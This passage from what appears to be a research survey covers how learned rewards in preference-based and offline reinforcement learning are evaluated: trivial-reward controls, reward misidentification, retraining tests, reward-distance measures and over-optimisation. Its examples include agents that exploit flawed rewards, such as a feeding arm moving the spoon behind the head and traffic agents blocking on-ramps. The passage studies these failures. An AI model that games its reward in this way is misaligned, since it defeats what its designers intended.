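| Half Cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Half Cheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 58% |
| Maze2D, small | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87% |
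| Maze2D, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |

The "medium" Hopper and Half Cheetah datasets come from partly trained agents, and the "random" ones from agents that act at random. In Maze2D, "medium" is the size of the maze. The Maze2D datasets show the ball travelling to randomly chosen places, so an agent that imitates them has no particular tendency to go to the target. On the medium Hopper dataset, by contrast, an agent given a constant reward does slightly better than one given the true reward.

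Shin and colleagues used only datasets with a degradation of about 20% or more in their experiments, and five of the 17 qualified. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The random Half Cheetah dataset is right at it, and would have missed the 25% cut-off used in an earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021). The figures for a simulated kitchen are also doubtful. One kitchen dataset has a reported degradation of 16.7%, but its agent scored 0.5 with the average reward and 0.3 with the true one, so the degradation should be zero.

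A degradation of zero can also mean that the agent failed with every reward. AWR's return on expert recordings of Half Cheetah was only 468 with the true reward, about a ninth of its return on the medium recordings, so its 0% degradation there is weak evidence about the data. BEAR provides better evidence because its return on the same expert recordings was 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with the average reward.

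For BCQ, BEAR and CQL, Shin and colleagues instead divided the loss by the absolute value of the true-reward return, which exaggerates small losses when that return is close to zero. On the random Half Cheetah data, for example, BCQ scored −0.6 with the true reward and its best uninformed agent scored −1.5, which they reported as a degradation of 134%. The table below applies the AWR formula to all four algorithms.

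| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Half Cheetah, medium | 3% | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| Half Cheetah, medium-replay | 5% | 6% | 14% | 73% |
| Half Cheetah, random | 20% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Merging traffic, random | 58% | 94% | 0% | 37% |
| Maze2D, small | 87% | 81% | 32% | 75% |
| Maze2D, medium | 86% | 74% | 0% | 71% |

How much the reward matters depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. CQL needs the true reward on the medium-replay Half Cheetah data, which mixes the behaviour of many policies, while AWR hardly uses it. BEAR's zeros for the merging traffic and the medium maze are failures, because even with the true reward it did worse there than a random policy.

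A learned reward's score should therefore be compared with the score from an uninformative reward. Shin and colleagues also trained AWR on rewards learned from an oracle teacher's comparisons, using disagreement sampling to choose the pairs. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100, the learned reward scored 93.5 in the small maze and 93.6 on the medium Hopper data. The constant average reward would score about 13 in the maze and 104 on Hopper. The comparisons therefore helped the agent a great deal in the maze, but it would have done better without them on Hopper.

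### The survival-instinct explanation

Imitation explains why an agent can match the recordings without a reward, but not why it might surpass them. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On D4RL's Hopper data, agents trained on these rewards with an offline algorithm called ATAC often did much better than the policy that made the recordings, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward. The reversed reward is the most surprising case, because an online agent would learn from it to fall over as soon as possible.

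Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and to a bias in the data. Pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay within the recorded behaviour in the long run, which they call a survival instinct. Behavioural cloning lacks this incentive because it copies each action without considering where it leads. The data are biased in the relevant way when behaviour that stays within the recordings also happens to be good.

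Their small example is a grid with a key worth 1 point and lava that loses 1 point. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava. The agent can stay at the key forever, so a recording that reaches it does not end. Pessimistic value iteration assigns the lowest possible value to anything that happens after a recording stops. It therefore values a path to the key above a path into the lava, whatever rewards the steps carry. The algorithm learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards, while behavioural cloning failed.

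Li and colleagues also prove that an agent trained on a wrong reward will be nearly optimal under the true one if, roughly,

- the dataset covers everything that the best policy does;
- the algorithm is pessimistic enough;
- any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible under the wrong reward is also nearly optimal under the true reward.

The last condition is very hard to meet with a reversed reward. The policy that maximises a reversed reward within the data is the worst one available there, so if it is nearly optimal, every policy that stays within the data is too. Expert recordings can meet the condition, because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Recordings of mediocre behaviour can also come close to meeting it if the bad recordings end early.

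To see how common this is, the researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. The D4RL results mostly fit the explanation:

- In the medium Hopper and Walker datasets, a fall ends the recording, so longer recordings have higher returns. ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, generally performed well with wrong rewards. IQL and CQL, which are more popular with practitioners, sometimes did.
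- The medium-replay datasets for the same robots contain many different ways of staying within the data, some better than others. Agents with wrong rewards usually did worse than agents with the true one.
- Half Cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length reveals nothing. Apart from the expert dataset, where imitation is enough, agents with wrong rewards at best matched the recorded behaviour in most cases.

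Hopper and Walker also stayed upright longer when trained with ATAC or PSPI, whatever the reward. A video of a robot staying upright is therefore weak evidence that its learned reward is higher for staying upright.

In Meta-World, Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts at each task, 10 by a scripted expert and 100 by the same expert with random noise added to its actions. Successful attempts ended with a signal that the pessimistic algorithms treat as lasting for ever, and failed ones timed out after 500 steps. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI usually did at least as well as behavioural cloning, and they did clearly better on three tasks: reaching, pushing and inserting a peg. But behavioural cloning often beat offline algorithms trained on the true reward, so these datasets are a poor test of any reward.

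Li and colleagues suggest measuring a dataset's bias by comparing an estimate of the best possible return, J, with the worst return W among agents trained on the three wrong rewards:

bias = J / max(J − W, 0).

If J is 100, the bias is 10 when W is 90 and 1.25 when W is 20. The bias was infinite for ATAC on the expert Hopper and Walker datasets, because even the worst of the wrong rewards produced an agent at least as good as the estimated best.

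### Tasks that the recordings alone do not solve

Shin and colleagues proposed new tasks in which the reward matters because they require behaviour the recordings don't demonstrate. In one dataset, a simulated point-shaped robot moves between random places in an open area. To teach it to patrol in counter-clockwise circles, a person compares short clips and prefers those in which it moves counter-clockwise. No recording contains a complete circle, but the learned reward is high for suitable positions and velocities, and the offline algorithm joins pieces of different recordings into an orbit. The researchers also used this dataset to teach clockwise orbits, a preference for the top of the area, and paths shaped like a 2 and a Z.

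A trivial reward must fail on at least some of these tasks because it is the same for all of them. An agent whose reward is always zero has no information about which task the person wants, and one policy can't circle in both directions at once.

The CartPole version allows a more exact argument. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of 200 random actions each, with the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls removed. They taught three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it counter-clockwise, all while keeping the cart in view.

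| Behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the recordings | Steps out of 200 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Clockwise spinning | 71 | 128 |
| Counter-clockwise spinning | 72 | 190 |

The pole can't spin both ways in the same step, so the two spinning scores of any single policy add up to at most 200. The two trained agents' scores add up to 318, which no method that ignores the person's answers could achieve. For balancing, the recordings are a reasonable stand-in for a zero-reward agent, because AWR with zero reward would only imitate them. Since every recording has the same length, a constant reward should not help either.

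In another task, the robot must reach a goal in a maze without entering a forbidden region. After 25 comparisons chosen by disagreement, the robot took a longer route around the region. A zero reward contains no information about the goal or the region.

These tasks have no agreed true reward, so the results are harder to compare. Shin and colleagues counted steps for CartPole but mostly relied on pictures for the orbits and shapes. They also ran a study in which six people taught both an orbit and a target in the medium Maze2D maze, which does have a true reward. All six succeeded with the orbit. In the maze, agents trained on 15 of one person's answers, chosen by disagreement, averaged 117, compared with 135 for the true reward and 35 for the better of the two trivial rewards. The sample is small, but this is fairly strong evidence that the answers themselves were responsible for the maze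 score.

### Reporting a trivial reward beside a learned one

The obvious control is to train an agent on a trivial reward, with the same dataset, algorithm and settings, and report its score beside every learned reward's. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards for offline benchmarks in general. A simple summary is the share of the available gain that the learned reward achieves:

share = (learned − trivial) / (true − trivial).

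This check requires a score for the true reward as well as the trivial one. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) explains that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward on expert data, and that it is generally difficult to train any policy on purely random data. If the true and trivial scores are close for either reason, the dataset can't separate good rewards from bad ones.

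In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets with this control in mind. They saved the experience of online agents during training until the agents succeeded about half the time, so the data contains a varied mix of good and bad behaviour. They checked each dataset with zero, random and reversed rewards. The table shows success rates for five of their eight Meta-World tasks of this kind, all with IQL. The learned rewards use 500 scripted comparisons. The standard method is a plain reward network with the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, LiRE, sorts segments into ranked lists, so that each answer contributes to many comparisons.

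| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Standard method | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 98% | 0.2% | 80% | 78% |
| Drawer Open | 100% | 26% | 98% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 79% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Button Press, from above | 88% | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Button Press, from above, with a wall | 56% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 79% |

On Sweep Into, an agent with no reward succeeds as often as the standard method, about 25% of the time, so the standard method's share is practically zero. Without this control, its success rate would look like partial learning. LiRE's share is (49.1 − 24.7) / (78.8 − 24.7) = 0.45, whereas dividing its score by the true-reward score would give 0.62. The standard method's share was no better than zero on the two button tasks either. Too little training of the reward network probably caused much of the problem. When Choi and colleagues trained the network for 5,000 passes through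 the answers instead of 300, the standard method's success rates on these three tasks rose to 36%, 33% and 25%.

Switching from D4RL to Meta-World isn't enough to ensure that a task requires an informative reward, because Li and colleagues' Meta-World datasets were often solvable with a wrong reward, while Choi and colleagues' were not. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this switch, citing Shin and colleagues' results, but whether it helps depends on how the data was collected. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and uses Choi and colleagues' datasets because training on them with wrong rewards had failed. That check used IQL, and a different algorithm may be less sensitive to the reward, so a new method should ideally repeat it. *Subspace Inference* does report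 scores for the true reward and a zero reward on every offline task.

Other papers still rely on D4RL. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which is typical of earlier work, uses 100 to 500 human answers per task on Hopper, Walker, a pen-turning hand and the kitchen. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) presents competitive D4RL scores as evidence for a reward inferred without labels. *SR-Reward* (2025), which learns from demonstrations, compares its D4RL results with both the true reward and behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning is a useful baseline, and is what AWR reduces to when the reward is zero, but it is too weak a control for a more pessimistic algorithm, which can beat it without any information about the task.

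At least one of the D4RL datasets that Luu and colleagues use, the medium-expert walker, fails the control, because a zero reward worked better than ten human labels. Many of the D4RL comparisons between crowd and scripted labels also use Hopper, Walker and Half Cheetah recordings, so the differences between the two kinds of label may be small partly because the labels mattered little. AntMaze may also fail the control, since IQL did about equally well there with every kind of reward. Neither Shin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested AntMaze, but a few runs with a reward of zero would show whether it does.

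## Learned rewards that pass the test and fail later

An offline agent can score well with a worthless reward because the recordings it trains on already contain good behaviour. Serious errors in the reward may not lower an online agent's score either, if they concern behaviour that the agent never tries.

### How an agent and its reward come to fit each other

Suppose the reward network in Walker-walk overrates two behaviours, hopping on one leg and rolling along the ground. The agent discovers hopping, so the next batch of clips includes it. The teacher prefers the other clips, and the network lowers its reward for hopping. The agent never discovers rolling, so no clip shows it and the network keeps overrating it. At the end of training the agent walks and its normalised return is close to 1, but the learned reward is still higher for rolling than for walking. Another agent trained on this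 learned reward, with different random starting weights, might find rolling early and never learn to walk.

The agent also benefits from having trained on earlier versions of the reward network. Early versions may have rewarded it for getting up from the ground, and later versions for taking longer strides. The agent can keep what it learned from each version, but a new agent trains only on the last one.

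McKinney and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants an agent for the exact environment it was trained in, since they can keep the agent and discard the reward. But they argue that such a method has learned a policy, and used the reward only as a training aid. Someone who has learned a reward should be able to use it to train a larger network or try a better algorithm.

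### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward learning without the loop's repeated corrections. They trained an expert on each task's true reward and recorded it while it took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. A script compared every pair of 324 recordings without error, which gave 52,326 answers. They trained a reward network on these answers, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings, and then trained a new agent on the frozen reward for a million steps.

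The tasks were Reacher (a two-jointed arm has to touch a target), Feeding (a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth), Itch Scratching and Lunar Lander. The table shows averages over three seeds. The numbers in brackets are for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 (3.4) | −42.7 (−5.6) | 10% (83%) |
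| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 (124) | −27 (129) | 60% (99%) |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 (10.3) | −47 (248) | 1% (97%) |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −1.4 (−6.3) | −747 (179) | none defined |

In all four tasks, the bad agent scores higher than the good one on the learned reward, so a failure to optimise the reward can't explain the results. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the reward predicts new comparisons well but an agent that maximises it behaves badly.

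In Feeding, the network learned to reward the wrong measure of distance. In most recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is its distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind the mouth. A reward equal to minus the distance and a reward equal to minus the position agree at 30, 10 and 0 centimetres. But when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the first reward is −20 and the second is +20, which is higher than the reward of 0 for reaching the mouth. The trained agent moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

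In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. High-reward states in the recordings had slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The agent then reached speeds far outside the recorded range, where the speed term outweighed everything else. On the test pairs, the same network ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in Reacher but not in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses. Hiding relevant inputs did a lot of harm. When the reward network had no information about the food, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent with the same restricted inputs, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.

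With all the relevant inputs, that experiment's learned reward led to 97% success, compared with 60% in the table, probably because the reward network was larger. A larger network helped in Feeding but not consistently in Reacher. The Feeding failure is therefore avoidable, but it is hard to detect from test accuracy. In Tien and colleagues' experiments with noisy answers, networks with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse agents than networks with 98.5%. Labels from B-Pref's Stoc and Skip teachers led to test accuracies at least as high as Oracle's, but far worse behaviour.

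More data did not reliably help either. When the number of comparisons in Reacher rose from 7,140 to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 96.2% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

Half Cheetah was a partial exception. With the two larger datasets, the good agent scored higher than the new one, or about the same, under the learned reward, so the poor results came mainly from the agent's training. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. B-Pref's walking tasks also reward speed, along with upright posture, so they may be less prone to misidentification than tasks like feeding someone.

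These experiments used a fixed set of comparisons. In B-Pref's loop, the teacher would see clips of the spinning arm and reject them. The results therefore apply most directly to offline methods and to any reward still in use after the queries stop.

### The retraining test

In the retraining test, researchers freeze the final learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and score that agent with the true reward. McKinney and colleagues credit Ibarz and colleagues with a small test of this kind on Atari games in 2018.

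McKinney and colleagues ran the test on the seals version of Half Cheetah. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments over 50 rounds, with a teacher equivalent to Stoc. They varied how much the original agent trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

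More training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. A researcher who judged the settings only by the original agents' returns, as B-Pref does, would have chosen the one that produced the least useful rewards.

McKinney and colleagues propose that the cause is that a well-trained agent produces mostly clips of good running. In one eight-million-step run, the comparisons were concentrated among segments with high true rewards, while those in a one-million-step run covered the range of rewards much better. A network trained on few comparisons that involve clumsy behaviour may be little help in training a new agent from scratch. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis. Adding clips of clumsy running to the eight-million-step data would test it.

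If they are right, a new agent can fail without exploiting any error in the reward. The reward might rank good running correctly but give nearly the same value to everything tried by an agent that can barely move. Comparing the two agents' learned returns, as with the good and poor walkers earlier, would help to show whether this had happened or whether the new agent had found behaviour that the reward overrates.

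Another experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows overrating more directly. An agent moves on a 20 × 20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. When they used a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When they averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

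Averaging works here because the networks' errors in unfamiliar places tend to differ. Suppose the best true reward is 10 and one network wrongly gives 15 to a cell in the outer room, while the other four give it 0. The average is 3, which is too low to attract the agent. But averaging would not correct an error that all five networks share, such as the preference for a spoon behind the head. The original agents did about equally well with one network or five, so the usual score would not justify training the extra four.

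The effect of extra training did not appear in a smaller grid, where new agents did about as well however long the originals had trained. The size of the effect with PEBBLE is also unclear, because PEBBLE averages three networks and explores before its first query, and the Half Cheetah experiments did neither. Running the retraining test on PEBBLE would need only computing time, with no extra answers from the teacher.

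### Changed dynamics and starting states

A retraining test in the original environment still can't show whether a reward works in other environments. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that B-Pref does not test how well learned rewards work under new dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) or from new starting states. DERAIL's InitShift task, described earlier, changes the starting state, but only on a very small scale.

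*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example of a learned reward that would fail if the dynamics changed. The true reward in a grid is 1 when the agent covers a goal block and 0 otherwise. A network trained on an expert's moves learned to respond to something correlated with success rather than to the agent covering the block. If the grid also contained an object that destroys the goal, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and get a true return of 0.

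Some differences between rewards are harmless in every environment. An agent's best behaviour stays the same if we multiply all rewards by a positive number, add a constant (in tasks without a variable end), or add shaping, the self-cancelling bonuses and penalties described earlier. Gleave and colleagues cite a proof that these are the only safe additions. For any other addition, there is some combination of reward and dynamics in which none of the previously best policies remains best.

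B-Pref's users could test transfer with fairly little extra work. They could freeze a reward learned on Walker-walk, make the robot's legs heavier or the floor more slippery, train a new agent on the frozen reward, and score it with the true reward. They would also have to train an agent on the true reward in the changed environment for comparison, because a heavier robot may walk more slowly whatever reward it gets.

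### B-Pref's own check on its rewards

Lee and colleagues examined the learned rewards as well as the scores. They ran agents trained by PEBBLE with the Oracle teacher and plotted the learned and true rewards at each step of an episode. In Walker-walk and Sweep Into, the two curves rise and fall together reasonably well, though their scales differ because the network's output is limited.

This check can reveal one important kind of error, where the agent finds a behaviour that the learned reward overrates. The learned reward is then high while the true reward is low. The check would have revealed the spinning arm in Reacher, for example.

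But the plots cover only what the trained agent does, which is behaviour the teacher has already corrected. They would not show the overrated rolling in the earlier example, or that a reward gives a beginner no guidance. They can also miss a misleading correlation. If the spoon always approaches from the front, a reward based on distance and one based on position produce identical curves. The plots also don't cover changed dynamics or rewards learned from teachers who make mistakes.

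They can also raise false alarms, because shaping can make two equivalent rewards look very different from step to step. Plotting the same rewards for a random agent, a half-trained agent and a retrained agent would make the check more informative, but researchers have developed better tools for comparing rewards that may include shaping.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues introduced a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions without training an agent on either. It first removes any shaping from each reward, using the formula

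C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

R is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, γ is the discount, and S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average for leaving s′. Shaping changes these averages by amounts that cancel its effect on R. The last term removes any constant.

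EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance runs from 0, for rewards that are equivalent on the sample, to 1, for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

In a small example with two rooms, X and Y, and a discount of 0.5, an agent chooses its next room at each step. The true reward is 1 whenever the agent ends a step in Y. One learned reward adds a shaping term to the true reward, with a bonus of 1 for ending a step in Y and a penalty of 2 for starting one there. Another rewards the agent only for entering Y from X.

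| Move | True | Shaped | Entry only | True, adjusted | Shaped, adjusted | Entry only, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward matches the true one on only one move, but the adjusted columns are identical, so the distance is 0. The entry-only reward matches on three of the four moves, but its correlation with the true reward is only 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.53. The distances rank the two rewards correctly, because an agent trained on the shaped reward goes to Y and stays there, while an agent trained on the entry-only reward keeps leaving Y to enter it again. Starting in X, the second agent gets a true return of 1.33 out of a possible 2.

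The sample of transitions strongly affects the EPIC distance. In Feeding, Tien and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward for one reward learned from Oracle's answers and one learned from Stoc's. The Stoc reward was closer on the transitions used for reward learning (0.136 against 0.165) but farther on the transitions that agents visited during training (0.164 against 0.130). A researcher who used only the reward-learning transitions would have picked the wrong reward.

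EPIC's adjustment also pairs states at random, so it includes physically impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward gives such a move an arbitrary value, because no training clip shows anything like it, and that value adds noise to the distance. The paper proposes DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to sample next states that are at least roughly possible. DARD ignores the same differences between rewards as EPIC. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, it predicted the performance of agents trained on learned rewards significantly better than the baselines did.

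*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) describes a family of measures that also ignore reward differences that average to zero over an action's possible results. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. One reward gives 0 for both, and another gives +10 for the first and −10 for the second. The average is 0 either way, so the difference can't affect which policy is better. STARC measures treat the two rewards as the same, while EPIC and DARD may not. But if the odds change to 60:40, the action is worth 2 under the second reward and still 0 under the first. A STARC distance of zero therefore applies to one environment, and someone who plans to use the reward elsewhere has to recalculate it with the new dynamics.

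Researchers are still refining these measures. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by scale, an added constant or shaping.

### What the distances guarantee

A distance is useful if a small value means that an agent trained on the learned reward will not do much worse than one trained on the true reward. The difference between the two agents' returns under the true reward is the regret, defined here for a whole policy instead of a single segment.

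| Measure | What its designers prove about regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | an upper limit for the best policies under the two rewards, which also holds in new environments if the sample covers what the agents do there |
| DARD | nothing |
| STARC | an upper and a lower limit on the worst case for any pair of policies, as a share of the range of possible returns, in one environment |

EPIC's limit is 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance and ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and depends on how well the sample of transitions covers the agents' behaviour. Suppose K and ‖R‖ are both 1, every reward is between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.99. Two policies' returns can then differ by at most 200, but the limit is 1,600 × D, which exceeds 200 when D is above 0.125. Even under these generous assumptions, the Feeding rewards above, with distances of 0.130 to 0.165, would get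 no useful guarantee.

*STARC* objects instead that EPIC's limit depends on the size of the rewards and not on how much the agent can gain or lose. When all policies earn nearly the same return, a tiny regret may be almost all the agent could lose. STARC therefore divides regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. In the two-room example this gap is 2, and the entry-only agent loses 0.67, or a third of it.

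A large STARC distance is also informative, because the lower limit means that for some pair of policies, following the learned reward loses a substantial share of the range. EPIC has no such limit, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no measure can have one for arbitrary environments. For example, if actions don't affect what happens next, every policy gets the same return and the regret is zero whatever the reward.

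In practice the advantage is noticeable but not overwhelming. *STARC* compares 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure. The rewards were randomly generated, not learned, so the comparison did not test DARD's main advantage, avoiding moves for which a learned reward is unreliable.

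Estimates of STARC distance are less accurate in continuous environments. In Reacher, a shaped version of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 from the true reward, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed true reward. This order is correct, so the estimates can rank several learned rewards. But a single reward with an estimate of 0.90 could still have a true distance of 0.

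All three measures need a second reward to compare with, which on a benchmark is the true reward. Gleave and colleagues say that such a comparison is rarely possible elsewhere, but suggest training a stand-in on a very large set of human answers. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the learned reward is at most 0.3 from the true one, but somebody has to establish that the stand-in is within 0.1. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be correct. This would help with errors that differ between methods, but several methods trained on recordings that only show approaches to the mouth from the front might well make the same mistake.

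### Training too long on a learned reward

Errors in a learned reward can do more damage as agents get better at maximising it. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned return keeps rising while the true return falls. Suppose an agent's true return is 600 after one million steps, 850 after two million and 400 after four million, while its learned return rises throughout. A benchmark that stops at two million steps reports 850 and does not measure the later drop.

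*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents PBRR, a method for correcting a reward that a person has written by hand, such as the average speed of traffic. Maximising that reward can lead cars to block a motorway's on-ramps, because the cars already on the motorway then move faster. PBRR learns a correction and adds it to the hand-written reward. It trains an agent on the current reward, then asks a teacher to compare the agent's episodes with those of a fixed reference policy. The teacher therefore sees behaviour that scores too highly soon after an agent finds it.

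PBRR also favours correcting a wrong ranking by lowering the reward for the worse episode, at least early on, because hand-written rewards tend to be too high for bad behaviour. Suppose the reward is 10 for an episode with a blocked ramp and 6 for an ordinary one, but the teacher prefers the ordinary one. Subtracting 5 from the first or adding 5 to the second would fix the order. Subtracting also seems safer, since raising the reward for the ordinary episode might make similar behaviour too attractive.

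With simulated answers, PBRR matched or beat every baseline on a set of tasks known for exploitable rewards, and it needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward from scratch. Its final reward is less well tested, because the method stops after learning the last correction, before any agent has trained on that reward. Retraining an agent on it would fill this gap, and researchers should plot the true return well past the point where they would normally stop training.

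More capable agents can also make the problem worse. McKinney and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which larger policy networks sometimes got more of a hand-designed reward but less of the true reward. A reward that seems safe with the fairly small networks in most of these benchmarks may not be safe with larger ones.

Tien and colleagues tried to fix this problem by penalising the agent for behaving unlike the clips that the reward network trained on, using another network to estimate how far the agent had strayed. The results got worse because the agent exploited the penalty as well. Related penalties, which keep an agent close to a reference policy, can work if the reference is already good, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, but there may be no such policy for a new task.

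### Rare failures and severe ones

An average over runs can hide most of these failures. Suppose ten agents, each trained on its own learned reward, get these normalised returns in a task that allows negative rewards:

0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, −1.50.

The interquartile mean is 0.94. It would still be 0.94 if the last score were 0.90 or −15, because the calculation discards the lowest scores. The ordinary mean of 0.70 reflects the bad run, but ten agents that all scored 0.70 would have the same mean. Someone choosing a method for a robot that feeds people would surely want to know whether all the agents perform about the same or one does far worse than the rest.

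Reporting a failure rate would help. If we count any score below zero as a failure, one of the ten runs here failed, but ten runs are too few to measure the rate well. Even if none had failed, the true rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 runs without a failure.

A failure rate also treats a score of −0.1 the same as one of −15, so researchers should report the worst score as well. In Feeding, the agents trained on the learned reward succeeded 60% of the time but averaged a true return of −27. If their successful episodes earned about 129, as they did for agents trained on the true reward, the failed ones must have averaged roughly −265.

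The worst of ten runs reflects only the policies those runs produced, while worst-case regret also covers policies that no run has produced yet. Worst-case regret is the largest possible loss in true return from switching to a policy whose return under the learned reward is at least as high, and STARC's distance gives an upper bound on it. It can be too pessimistic, because training may never find the worst such policy. But it matters to anyone who plans to use the reward with a stronger algorithm, which is more likely to find that policy.

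Retraining tests can also show where failures come from if researchers keep the results for each reward separate. With ten rewards and five new agents trained on each, five failures among the 50 agents might mean that one reward fails every time, or that five rewards each fail once. In the first case, it would be worth finding and discarding the bad reward. In the second, half of the rewards have produced at least one failure, and the other half might also fail if more agents were trained on them.

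## Evaluation without a known reward: physical robots, route planning and human-judged tasks

Every test in the previous section uses the true reward, either to score a retrained agent or to measure how far a learned reward is from it. Physical robots, road networks and building tasks in video games have no known reward formula, so researchers have to rely on people's judgments, records of what people did, or another model's estimates.

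### What changes outside the simulator

B-Pref's agents receive exact measurements of every joint and object. A real arm usually has its joint angles and some camera images, and the cameras may miss the important part of the scene. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,117 videos of real robots by how much evidence each camera view gives for judging the task. More than a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence.

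A simulator also resets the objects instantly after each attempt, whereas a person usually has to put them back on a real table. In robot experiments in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per episode, so each run needed at least 86 episodes. B-Pref's arm tasks allow a million steps, or more than 14,000 episodes at 70 steps each. At one minute per episode, including the reset, they would take about 240 hours.

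Exploration is also a problem, because PEBBLE's initial exploration phase could make a real arm hit the table or the person beside it. Kim and colleagues warn that preference learning during training may expose users or hardware to unsafe behaviour. The robot studies below therefore start from recorded demonstrations or a policy that already works some of the time.

Physical contact is hard to simulate and hard for robots to handle well. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tests seven policies on low-cost robot arms, with about 30 attempts per policy on each task. The best combinations of policy and task succeed 60% to 86% of the time, but no policy ever clips a cable into place. A policy that fails all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 10%. Grippers also wear, cables loosen and cameras shift as the robots work, so policies tested at different times may not face quite the same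 task.

*ArmnetBench v0.1* relies on an operator to judge the outcome of each attempt, whereas Meta-World uses a program to check for success, such as whether a button is down. ArmnetBench reports both a strict success rate and a lenient one that includes poor-quality completions. Neither rate provides step-by-step credit, as B-Pref's dense rewards do.

### Preference experiments on robot arms

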